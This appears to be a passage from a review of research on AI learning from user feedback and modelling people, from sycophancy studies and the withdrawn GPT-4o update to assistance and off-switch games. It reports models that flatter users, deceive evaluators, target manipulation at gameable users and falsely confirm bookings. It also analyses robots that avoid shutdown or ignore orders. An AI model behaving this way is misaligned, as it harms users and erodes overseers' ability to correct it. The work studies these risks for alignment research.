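All the users in these experiments were simulated. The researchers decided which users would reward harm, and some situations were artificial. For example, the booking tool always failed, and users who took a risk had a good experience. Real users might give negative feedback on a false booking confirmation as soon as they reached the airport.

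Williams and colleagues acknowledge this but say they wanted to show that such behaviour can emerge, not to estimate how often it does. The targeting result also means that it could emerge even if only a small minority of real users resembled the gameable ones. Repeatedly deploying such a model to real people would be expensive and possibly unethical, so they point instead to the study by Wen and colleagues, in which RLHF made models better at misleading human evaluators.

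This reply is a convincing argument that manipulation is possible. But in Wen and colleagues' study, the evaluators judged answers and programs, and the models had no profiles of the evaluators. The study therefore supports the results about deception more than those about targeting.

Williams and colleagues also note that the best-known cases of chatbots encouraging vulnerable people to do serious harm came from companies publicly known to optimise user feedback. They suggest the two may be linked, but we can't tell from these cases whether the feedback caused the behaviour.

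### Heart reactions and farewells

Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) provide some direct evidence from real users in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*. They trained a reward model to predict which of the Meta chatbot's replies would get a heart reaction, then combined this reward with others for helpfulness and safety to train a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. They tested three versions on live users, with at least a million prompts for each version.

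| Weight on hearts | Change in rate of hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

People often leave a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to get one. The model trained with the highest weight began ending conversations unnecessarily, and sometimes said goodbye in reply after reply. Both trained versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original. The system treated the heart as a response to the farewell, when the user was probably responding to the whole conversation.

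Saying goodbye too often is much less serious than encouraging theft. Han and colleagues also saw no obvious gaming in the version that gave approval less weight, so a developer can limit the problem by reducing that weight. But the reward model sometimes penalised appropriate refusals and was poor at telling true answers from false ones. The largest gains in hearts came from role-play, relationship support and companionship, where an assistant that seeks approval could do more harm than in a request for a recipe.

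The published results are averages across users or types of conversation, so they don't show whether the model treated some kinds of people differently. Targeting would be harder to learn than it was in the simulations because feedback is sparse, with about 0.1% of messages receiving a heart. If 2% of users were gameable and reacted at the same rate, a million messages would contain 20 hearts from them. A billion messages would contain 20,000, which might be enough for the model to learn targeting.

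### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, which 500 million people were using each week. The updated model flattered users, reinforced their doubts and anger, and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

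OpenAI gave a fuller account in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs up and thumbs down. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and that user feedback had probably amplified the shift. Because several things changed at once, the account doesn't show how much of the problem the new reward caused.

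Users' approval helped train the model and also helped justify its release. Automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and went ahead because of the users' response. A test of whether people like a model will not expose flattery if they like being flattered.

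OpenAI said afterwards that it would treat behaviour problems as reasons to block a release, even when user tests looked good, and would add tests for sycophancy.

### What people reward, and what it does to them

Researchers had described the problem before this incident. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), by Sharma, Tong and colleagues, tested whether models would give up correct answers when a user questioned them, and whether they would judge a piece of work more kindly when the user claimed to have written it. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, cite it as evidence that people's recorded preferences can favour agreement even when agreeing is no more truthful. Such preferences are a plausible explanation for sycophancy, but they don't show how flattery affects people who ask a chatbot for help with their own problems.

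*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 models with human advisers. The models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than the humans did. When Reddit readers judged that a poster had behaved badly, the models still took the poster's side 51% of the time.

In one experiment by Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their lives with either a flattering or a more critical chatbot. Those who used the flattering chatbot rated themselves as 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to repair the relationship, but they trusted the chatbot more and thought its replies were better. In an earlier version of the article (2025), the difference in perceived quality was 9%.

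In related experiments with imagined conflicts, neither a human-sounding style nor the belief that an AI had written the reply significantly changed these judgements. The experiments measured what people intended to do, so they don't show how many apologies flattery prevented. Some participants may also have been right about their own conflicts. But the study shows that ratings can rise while people's willingness to make amends falls, and training a system on those ratings would reward replies that have this effect.

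The effects can last beyond a single conversation. The longest experiment in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) ran for three weeks with 1,364 people, most of whom discussed personal matters with a chatbot. At the end, those with a flattering chatbot were slightly less satisfied with their real social contacts than those with a neutral one (5.51 versus 5.70 on a seven-point scale). They did not spend less time with other people.

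In a separate experiment, 500 people tried a flattering, a neutral and a challenging chatbot without labels, and 54.6% chose to continue with the flattering one. They were more likely than the others to say that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to. People who preferred the challenging chatbot more often mentioned objective advice. Approval can therefore reflect different benefits for different people, and a thumbs up doesn't show which benefit the user had in mind.

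More flattery does not always win more approval. Naveed and Fain gave GPT-5.4-mini, a small 2026 model, different instructions and had about 400 people use it to discuss policy or improve an email. When a user kept pushing for a wrong answer, the model's accuracy on factual questions fell to 59.6% with no special instructions, 81.9% with instructions to be objective, and 8.7% with instructions to flatter heavily. Participants found the objective version less respectful and less satisfying than the others, but they did not rate the flattering versions significantly higher than the one with no special instructions.

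On these measures, a developer would lose approval by making the model more objective and gain little by making it more flattering. The objective version was more accurate, but this did not lead to significantly better emails, so users may have had little chance to notice the greater accuracy.

Data from a deployed chatbot suggest the same thing. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used automated classifiers to search 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for signs that the assistant might distort users' beliefs or values, or lead them to act against their values. The most common severe problem, the potential to distort a user's view of reality, occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations.

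In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for such harm got a thumbs up more often than average. Users may have valued the support or the convenience rather than the harmful part of the reply. A reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers also sometimes preferred the riskier replies.

Waiting before asking for feedback would help with some of these cases. Some users regretted sending personal messages that the assistant had written, saying things like "it wasn't me". But most users who acted on false beliefs that the assistant had supported still held those beliefs afterwards, so they would probably still give a thumbs up if asked later.

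### Should an assistant know its user better?

Despite these risks, there is a strong case for personal assistants that learn what each user wants. Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, argues that current training serves an average user who may not exist. It favours the majority's preferences, as in the earlier example of raters who disagreed, and works worst for people whose tastes are unusual in several ways at once, such as in both formality and detail. Gârbacea cites a benchmark on which personalised models did 15–30% better than other models, and adds that personalisation lets people live by their own preferences instead of the dominant group's.

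The same knowledge can expose a user's weaknesses. One of the simulated users in the therapy experiments was an IT manager who had high blood pressure and wanted to quit smoking. According to his profile, he was easily influenced by experts on health and technology. A helpful assistant could remind him of medical advice, but one trained to win his approval could use its air of authority to reassure him that smoking was fine.

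Williams and colleagues point out that a model usually knows nothing about the paid rater who will judge its answer, so it can learn only tricks that work on raters in general. With user feedback, it can learn tricks that work on a particular kind of person. They compare this to a backdoor, a hidden behaviour triggered only by a certain cue, and expect the problem to get worse if each user has a separately trained model.

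Gârbacea also lists manipulation as a risk, but considers it manageable if every personal model has to stay within the same safety limits. The disagreement is therefore largely about whether developers can enforce those limits. Enforcing them seems feasible for preferences about length, formality or technical detail, which provide many of Gârbacea's examples. The booking experiment gives less reason for confidence about subtle influence, because its filter stopped the lies but not the steering.

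Giving users more control would only partly solve the problem. After withdrawing the GPT-4o update, OpenAI promised more personalisation, including a choice of personalities. This would help people who dislike flattery, but the experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues suggests that many others would choose flattery.

Withholding personal information doesn't fully prevent manipulation either. It would work in the example with 2% gameable users, because a model that couldn't tell them apart would get its best average rating by being honest with everyone. Encouraging everyone would lower that average from 7.92 to 2.16. But if most users prefer flattery, as they did in several of these studies, a model trained on their approval can learn to flatter without knowing anything about them.

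## Systems that allow for being wrong about the person

Every remedy so far, even a careful one such as modelling what an evaluator believes or limiting how far a system may influence its users, relies on assumptions about people that may be false. Some researchers therefore expect systems to misjudge people, and look for designs that reduce the resulting harm. A system designed this way could stay uncertain about what the person wants, learn less from behaviour it can't explain, ask questions, or avoid modelling people where the task allows it.

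### A shared goal that only the person knows

In ordinary inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), a system watches someone who acts as if alone. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) instead describes a game between a human and a robot, later called an assistance game. Both players receive the human's reward, R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), which depends on the state, both players' actions and θ, which stands for what the human wants. Only the human knows θ. The robot starts with a prior over θ and updates it as the human acts.

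The robot is scored on the true reward, not the human's approval, so it gains nothing from merely looking helpful. *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (2017) points out that the human also has a reason to behave informatively, because a better-informed robot is more useful. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) gives an example in which a human and a robot cook a recipe that only the human knows. Someone acting alone would pick any ingredient the recipe allows. In the solution to the game, the human sometimes waits instead, because taking an ingredient would be more likely to confuse the robot.

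Signals like this work only if the robot's model of the human is right about when people send them. If the cook paused to answer the phone, the robot would wrongly treat the pause as information about the recipe.

### Why an uncertain system would accept a veto

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) applies the same idea to shutdown. A robot is considering an action worth U to the human, but it doesn't know U. It can act without consulting the human, switch itself off for a value of 0, or propose the action and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the robot off.

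Suppose a shopping assistant is about to place a large order. It estimates a 70% chance that the order is worth 4 units to the customer and a 30% chance that it is worth −6. Ordering at once is worth 0.7 × 4 − 0.3 × 6 = 1 unit on average. If the assistant waits, and the customer vetoes the order only when it is bad, the average rises to 0.7 × 4 = 2.8 units, because the veto prevents an expected loss of 0.3 × 6 = 1.8 units.

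| Assistant's confidence that the order is good | Order at once | Wait, customer always judges correctly | Wait, customer correct 90% of the time | Wait, customer correct 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1.0 | 2.8 | 2.3 | 0.96 |
| 95% | 3.5 | 3.8 | 3.4 | 2.2 |
| 100% | 4.0 | 4.0 | 3.6 | 2.4 |

An assistant that is 70% confident should wait if the customer judges correctly more than about 61% of the time. At 95% confidence, that threshold rises to about 93%. An assistant that is certain never gains by waiting, and it will bypass any customer who might make a mistake.

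Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a robot never loses by waiting for a rational human, and that it strictly gains if it thinks the action could be either good or bad. They also analyse a human who makes Boltzmann-style mistakes. If the robot's belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², then

gain from waiting = σ² × E[slope] − |μ| × P(override)

The slope is how much the chance of approval rises as U rises, and P(override) is the chance that the human goes against the robot's best guess. The robot therefore has more reason to wait if it is uncertain and the human's decisions closely follow what is good for them, and less if it already strongly favours one option. Less reason to wait is sometimes appropriate, as with a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not let the child switch it off.

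A designer can't solve this by making the robot as uncertain as possible, because too much uncertainty makes it ineffective, and the loss grows with the number of actions it has to choose from. The robot is most useful when its uncertainty matches the evidence. The game also leaves out other sources of information. If the robot had them, it might disable the switch, use them to learn more, and then decide for itself.

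Later work confirms that uncertainty is necessary but shows that it isn't enough. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), a robot facing an imperfectly rational human leaves the off switch alone only if the robot is uncertain. But in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), the robot may know things that the human doesn't, and it sometimes avoids shutdown even when the human is perfectly rational. For example, the shopping assistant may know that an odd-looking order replaces a recalled car seat. The customer doesn't know this and would veto the order, so the assistant does better to go ahead. Giving the robot a limited way to explain itself can even make it defer less.

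*Human Control* (2023) proves that a robot in an assistance game will respect shutdown requests under four conditions. These include that the human never asks for shutdown when it isn't needed and that the robot knows what the human has observed, both of which are hard to guarantee for real people.

### When the model behind the uncertainty is wrong

In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) study a robot that receives an order at each step and can obey it or do something else. They prove that the best possible robot obeys every order only if the human is rational. If the human makes mistakes, a robot that infers the human's preferences, θ, from the orders can do better than one that obeys blindly, and in the long run it follows only the orders that are right. The more erratic the human, the more the robot can eventually contribute, although the robot takes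 longer to learn.

This assumes that the robot has the right model. In simulations, robots whose models included irrelevant features were more obedient than they would have been with the right model, but still did better than robots that always obeyed. Robots whose models lacked relevant features were less obedient than they should have been, and sometimes did worse than if they had always obeyed.

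Suppose a robot guide compares routes only by distance, and its owner tells it to take the middle of three routes because the shortest has pollen and the longest has roadworks. A preference about distance alone would favour either the shortest route or the longest, never the middle one. Whatever preference the robot infers, it overrides the order, because it can't take pollen or roadworks into account. Milli and colleagues suggest giving robots too many features rather than too few.

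A wrong noise level β can do less damage. As before, it only rescales a maximum-likelihood estimate of θ, so a robot that acts on that estimate behaves the same way. A wrong β can still change the behaviour of the Bayesian robot, which is best when the model is right, because β affects how much weight the robot gives the orders relative to its prior.

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows how a programming error can completely remove a robot's incentive to defer. In its example, a safe action always gives the human 1 unit. A risky action gives 2 units if θ is 0 and −50 if θ is 1, with both values equally likely. There is a 10% chance that a sign error in the reward function makes the robot value the risky action at 54 instead of −50 when θ is 1. The faulty robot then prefers the risky action for either value of θ and ignores any order to avoid it. As a result, the human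 loses 50 units 5% of the time, an average loss of 2.5 units, which is more than the human can gain on average from all the other cases.

Adding an off switch to this game doesn't help. The faulty robot is uncertain about θ, as it should be under the theory, but no value of θ that it considers gives it a reason to shut down. If it learns that θ is 1, it prefers the risky action even more strongly.

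Engineers could hard-code the robot to stop when told to. The human can then order the safe action and switch the robot off if it disobeys, which is worth 0.9 units on average. But a faulty robot will avoid the point where the switch works if it can reach its goal another way. A large reward for shutting down makes correctly working robots shut down too. Engineers could instead set the reward equal to what the robot expects to lose by shutting down. This works if avoiding the switch leaves the robot worse off, but fails if avoiding it brings even a slight benefit.

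Ordinary testing would probably catch a sign error this blatant. Carey replies that a wrong prior or discount factor can cause similar problems and is much easier to miss. He proposes making shutdown depend on a small module that engineers can verify, so that shutdown still works when the rest of the system is wrong. He considers this compatible with assistance games, but stopping a faulty robot from avoiding the module remains an open problem.

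### People who don't know what they want

An assistance game also assumes that the person knows θ. Stuart Armstrong argues in *Reward functions and updating assumptions can hide a multitude of sins* that, under this assumption, a system can be rewarded for manipulating the person. Suppose a system predicts that someone would refuse heroin if asked today, but would accept it if asked after a first dose. If the system assumes that the person knows what they want and is trying to communicate it, it has to find a single reward function that explains both answers. It could conclude that the person wants heroin if the system gives them a dose before asking, and doesn't want it otherwise.

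If this reward function gives 10 units for heroin in the first case and 2 for an ordinary evening, the system's best policy is to administer the drug without asking. The system can reach this policy while following Bayes' rule throughout. It doesn't need to see anyone take heroin, because it can predict what the person would say.

As with Bob and Diana earlier, a change that follows the same pattern can be welcome. Armstrong gives the example of someone who feels sick at the thought of strawberries but would come to love them after trying them a few times. Most people would let an assistant gently argue for strawberries but not for heroin. The wording of a system's question also matters, since some phrasings would lead the same person to give the opposite answer.

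The AI researcher Rohin Shah replied that a system which plays an assistance game optimally can't rig its own learning, because the reward is fixed and the system can't expect to shift its beliefs in a chosen direction. This answers the version of the worry in which a system deliberately feeds misleading evidence to a separate part that estimates preferences. But Shah agrees that it would probably be unsafe to infer rewards by assuming that people are rational. In the heroin example, the system correctly optimises a reward function that it should never have considered plausible, without rigging its learning.

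Armstrong grants that an assistance game is slightly safer than ordinary IRL, since the person can say "don't give me heroin". He thinks this advantage disappears for a system that can already predict everything the person would say.

### A building assistant with 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals

For years, researchers could solve assistance games only when there were few possible goals, typically fewer than 20. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) scaled the approach up to a version of the building game Minecraft with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses. Only the player sees a blueprint of the house. The player and the assistant both gain 1 point for each correct change to a block and lose 1 for each wrong one.

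Trained with a standard reinforcement-learning method, the assistant learned to do almost nothing, because most of its early guesses were wrong and lost points. AssistanceZero separates guessing from acting by using a neural network to predict which block belongs in each position and what the player will do next. The assistant then uses these predictions to search for good moves.

The assistant also needed a simulated player to train with. Laidlaw and colleagues recorded five people building houses in 18 sessions and compared several models of human behaviour with the recordings. The table shows three of these models. A lower prediction error means the model gave higher probabilities to what people did.

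| Human model | Prediction error | Share of the house built alone in 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Approximate Boltzmann rationality | 12.2 | 99% |
| Imitation of the recordings | 1.9 | 41% |
| Imitation combined with planning | 2.0 | 75% |
| Real people | – | 80% |

The usual assumption of noisy optimality predicted people's actions very poorly. The combined model came closest to real people overall, and assistants trained with models of this type did best.

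With the combined model as the player, the assistant built 26% of the house and reduced the player's actions from 245 to 179. A second assistant, which imitated an expert human helper, built 3%. Real participants rated the new assistant's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitating assistant and 4.0 for an expert human. They also needed significantly fewer actions with the new assistant than when they built alone. If the assistant made the walls too tall and the player broke one of the extra blocks, the assistant removed the others.

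The study shows that an assistant can be useful while it remains uncertain which of an enormous number of goals a person has. However, the conditions were favourable because the players had a fixed blueprint, so they always knew exactly what they wanted. The results therefore don't address Armstrong's objection. The game also had no off switch.

Laidlaw and colleagues suggest training chatbots in a similar way. One language model would play a user with a written task, and another would judge whether the chatbot had completed it. The chatbot would have a reason to ask clarifying questions, and would gain nothing by fooling the simulated user unless it also fooled the judge. But the chatbot would learn to help simulated users, so any difference between them and real people would be an error in its human model.

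### Learning less from behaviour that doesn't fit

A system that stays uncertain among several possible rewards can still go wrong if none of them matches what the person wants. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a person who pushes a robot's arm down to keep a cup close to the table. The robot has no feature for height above the table, so it treats the push as evidence about something else. The paper proposes that the robot should also check whether any of its rewards explains the push.

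Their method infers β along with the reward parameters θ, instead of fixing β in advance:

P(θ, β | push) ∝ P(push | θ, β) × P(θ, β)

If some reward explains the pushes well, a high β becomes likely and the robot learns from them as usual. If none does, a low β becomes likely for every reward. The robot then treats the pushes as close to random and hardly changes its estimate of the reward.

Suppose the robot considers two rewards equally likely, and the person can push the arm up, sideways or down. Under reward A, these pushes are worth 3, 0 and 1. Under reward B, they are worth 0, 3 and 0. The person pushes down three times because of the table, which neither reward includes. A robot that fixes β at 1 concludes that A is 16 times as likely as B. A robot that starts with equal probability on β being 0 or 1 ends up with a 98% probability that β is 0, and concludes that A is only 1.04 times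 as likely as B.

Bobu and colleagues tested the method on people's demonstrations and, in a user study, on physical corrections to a robot arm. They call the results promising but note that the tasks involved only a few features. A more basic problem, they say, is that a robot that considers many possible rewards can often find one that roughly explains what the person did, and so mistake a gap in its own model for slight noise in the person's behaviour. The robot may then need a lot of varied input to notice the gap. This conflicts with Milli and colleagues' advice to include extra features, since a richer model makes the robot more obedient but can also make its mistakes harder to detect.

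Milli and colleagues propose a simpler check for a robot that takes orders. The robot obeys and records every order for a trial period. For each order, it then estimates the reward from that order alone and checks whether it would have chosen the same action. If its reward model includes the right features, its choice should nearly always match the order. If the two often differ, the robot keeps obeying. In simulations with ten trial orders, this check improved the performance of robots that lacked features and did not worsen that of robots that had them all.

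Carey gives a case that this check would miss. Suppose a robot can't tell a good action from a bad one and records both as the same action. It sees the human choose this action every time, concludes that its model predicts people perfectly, and then carries out the bad version. Similarly, in the earlier example of the walker, the wrong noise level fitted the walks perfectly. A good fit is therefore much weaker evidence for a model than a poor fit is against it.

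The robot also can't tell from low confidence what is wrong. The person may be careless, or may care about something the robot can't represent. Learning less is sensible in both cases, but the robot should gather more data if the person is careless and ask the person a question if its model is missing a feature.

### Asking about what is unclear

Demonstrations can leave a feature unclear for two reasons. Suppose someone shows a robot how to carry a mug of coffee and passes a laptop at a different distance each time. They may not care about the laptop, or they may have been concentrating on keeping the mug upright. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, model this by giving each feature its own attention level βᵢ:

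P(path) ∝ exp( Σ βᵢ θᵢ fᵢ )

where fᵢ is the path's total for feature i and θᵢ is how much the person cares about it. If βᵢ is near zero, the demonstrations reveal nothing about θᵢ. The robot looks for features that vary more than they should if the person had been attending to them. A language model filters out those that probably don't matter. The robot then says, for example, that it is uncertain how to handle the distance to the laptop, and asks for new demonstrations.

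Twelve people gave demonstrations to a real robot arm without guidance, after watching its current behaviour, or after an explanation of which feature it was uncertain about. The reward function learned from their demonstrations improved by 0.021 after the explanation, on a scale where 1 is the full range of rewards. It got worse by 0.018 without guidance and by 0.016 after people had watched the robot. People who only watched often misidentified what the robot had failed to learn.

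Most of this gain came from interpreting the demonstrations correctly, because the explanation gave the robot good grounds to assume that people had attended mainly to the feature it named. When the researchers instead treated these people as attending to everything equally, the same demonstrations made the reward worse by 0.017. When they assumed attention to the unclear feature in all three conditions, the differences between conditions were no longer significant.

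*Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), a later study by the same researchers, replaces new demonstrations with easier questions, in which the robot shows two possible paths and asks which is better. To choose the paths, the robot keeps what it learned about well-demonstrated features, discards its conclusions about unclear ones, and assumes that irrelevant ones have little weight. It then picks the pair whose comparison should be most informative.

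In simulations, this improved behaviour over a standard method by 13.0% after five questions and 11.3% after ten. The largest gain was 30.8%, after four questions in one setting. In a study with 12 people, the new starting beliefs and the explanations each significantly improved the learned reward, and combining them helped more than the sum of their separate gains. Explanations also made the questions easier to answer, although participants didn't significantly prefer any version. In both user studies, the researchers told the robot which feature was unclear, so neither study tested whether the robot could work this out itself.

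In the simulations, the robot had to work out for itself which features were unclear. When it wrongly flagged a feature that people had demonstrated well, it discarded good information and performed worse until it had received enough answers to replace it. Explanations could also narrow people's attention too much. With one unclear feature, the learned reward improved over the first few questions and then declined, because the answers no longer showed how to weigh that feature against the others.

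The robot can also misread the answers, because after telling people to focus on one feature, it assumes that their choices depend on that feature alone. Suppose it asks someone to focus on its distance from people, then shows them two paths. One stays far from people but passes close to a laptop, and the other does the reverse. If the person chooses the second path to protect the laptop, the robot will infer that they want it to move close to people. This could easily happen, since one participant said they liked balancing the features themselves.

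### When a question is worth its cost

Questions take up people's time, so a system also has to decide when to ask. *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?* (Pathak and Krishna, 2026) studies robots that must find out why a task failed. It assigns a penalty of 1 to a correct repair, 11 to a wrong one (including the retry) and 3 to a question. The person gives the right answer 80% of the time, an unhelpful one 15% of the time and a wrong one 5% of the time. The same arithmetic applies to finding out what someone wants.

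If the robot's own diagnosis has a 40% chance of being right, acting on it costs 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 11 = 7 units on average. Asking first costs

3 + 0.8 × 1 + 0.15 × 7 + 0.05 × 11 = 5.4

The robot should therefore ask. At 80% it should act, and the threshold between asking and acting is about 59%. If asking loses 6 units instead of 3, the threshold falls to 24%.

This calculation includes a small model of the human, which is how reliable their answers are. Suppose people are right only 50% of the time and wrong 35% of the time. Asking then incurs a loss of 8.4 units when the robot's diagnosis is 40% reliable, so a robot that still assumes 80% accuracy will ask when it should act.

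Pathak and Krishna tested six open vision-language models in a simulator. The models' stated confidence didn't indicate whether their diagnoses were right, and they asked questions at about the same rate when the penalty for asking was four times as large. Asking one question raised their accuracy to between 70% and 81%, close to the simulated person's 80% reliability. The models used answers well but were poor at deciding when to ask, so Pathak and Krishna recommend basing that decision on measured accuracy rather than on a model's stated confidence.

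Asking about an unsafe instruction can also create a risk, because a person who insists may get the robot to carry it out. *CATWAY* (2026) describes a robot that chooses whether to carry out an instruction, ask about it or refuse it, depending on the expected loss. The method includes a penalty for asking about unsafe instructions to account for this risk.

### Doing without a model of people

In *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019), Kumar and Garrabrant argue for more research on AI systems that don't model people at all. A system that can predict how people will react can manipulate them more easily, because it can choose what to show them. In the experiments on user feedback in the previous section, the chatbot needed only weak cues about its users to learn whom to mislead. A system that designs batteries from chemical data and laboratory tests has much less information about people. It also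 has no representation of what people want that a programmer could accidentally reverse, as in Carey's example.

A system's model of humans can also make its errors harder to notice. When engineers review a battery design, their approval is useful evidence that the design is good because the system did not optimise it to win their approval. If the system had learned what reviewers like, their approval would be weaker evidence.

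Wen and colleagues found that evaluators' approval of wrong programs rose from 29.6% to 47.9%. If half of all programs were wrong and evaluators approved every correct one, this rise would increase the share of approved programs that were wrong from 23% to 32%.

However, the reward in that task came from two easy tests and contained no explicit model of the evaluators. Leaving people out of the reward therefore isn't enough if the tests miss the same problems as the reviewers. The approach is safer when the tests cover nearly everything that matters, as when a computer checks every step of a proof.

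The main reply to Kumar and Garrabrant is that useful assistance usually requires a model of the person. An assistant that couldn't represent a false belief couldn't work out that the walker needs to be told the café is closed. In the building game, the assistant had to predict the player's actions, and it did better when it trained with a more realistic human model. Even the battery system needs someone to decide how to trade cost against safety, and that decision depends on what people want.

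It may also be impossible to keep models of people out of some systems. A language model learns a great deal about people from the text it trains on, whatever its developers intend it for. Avoiding models of people is therefore most realistic for systems that train on physical or mathematical data and have goals that people can state and test precisely, but a personal assistant meets neither condition.
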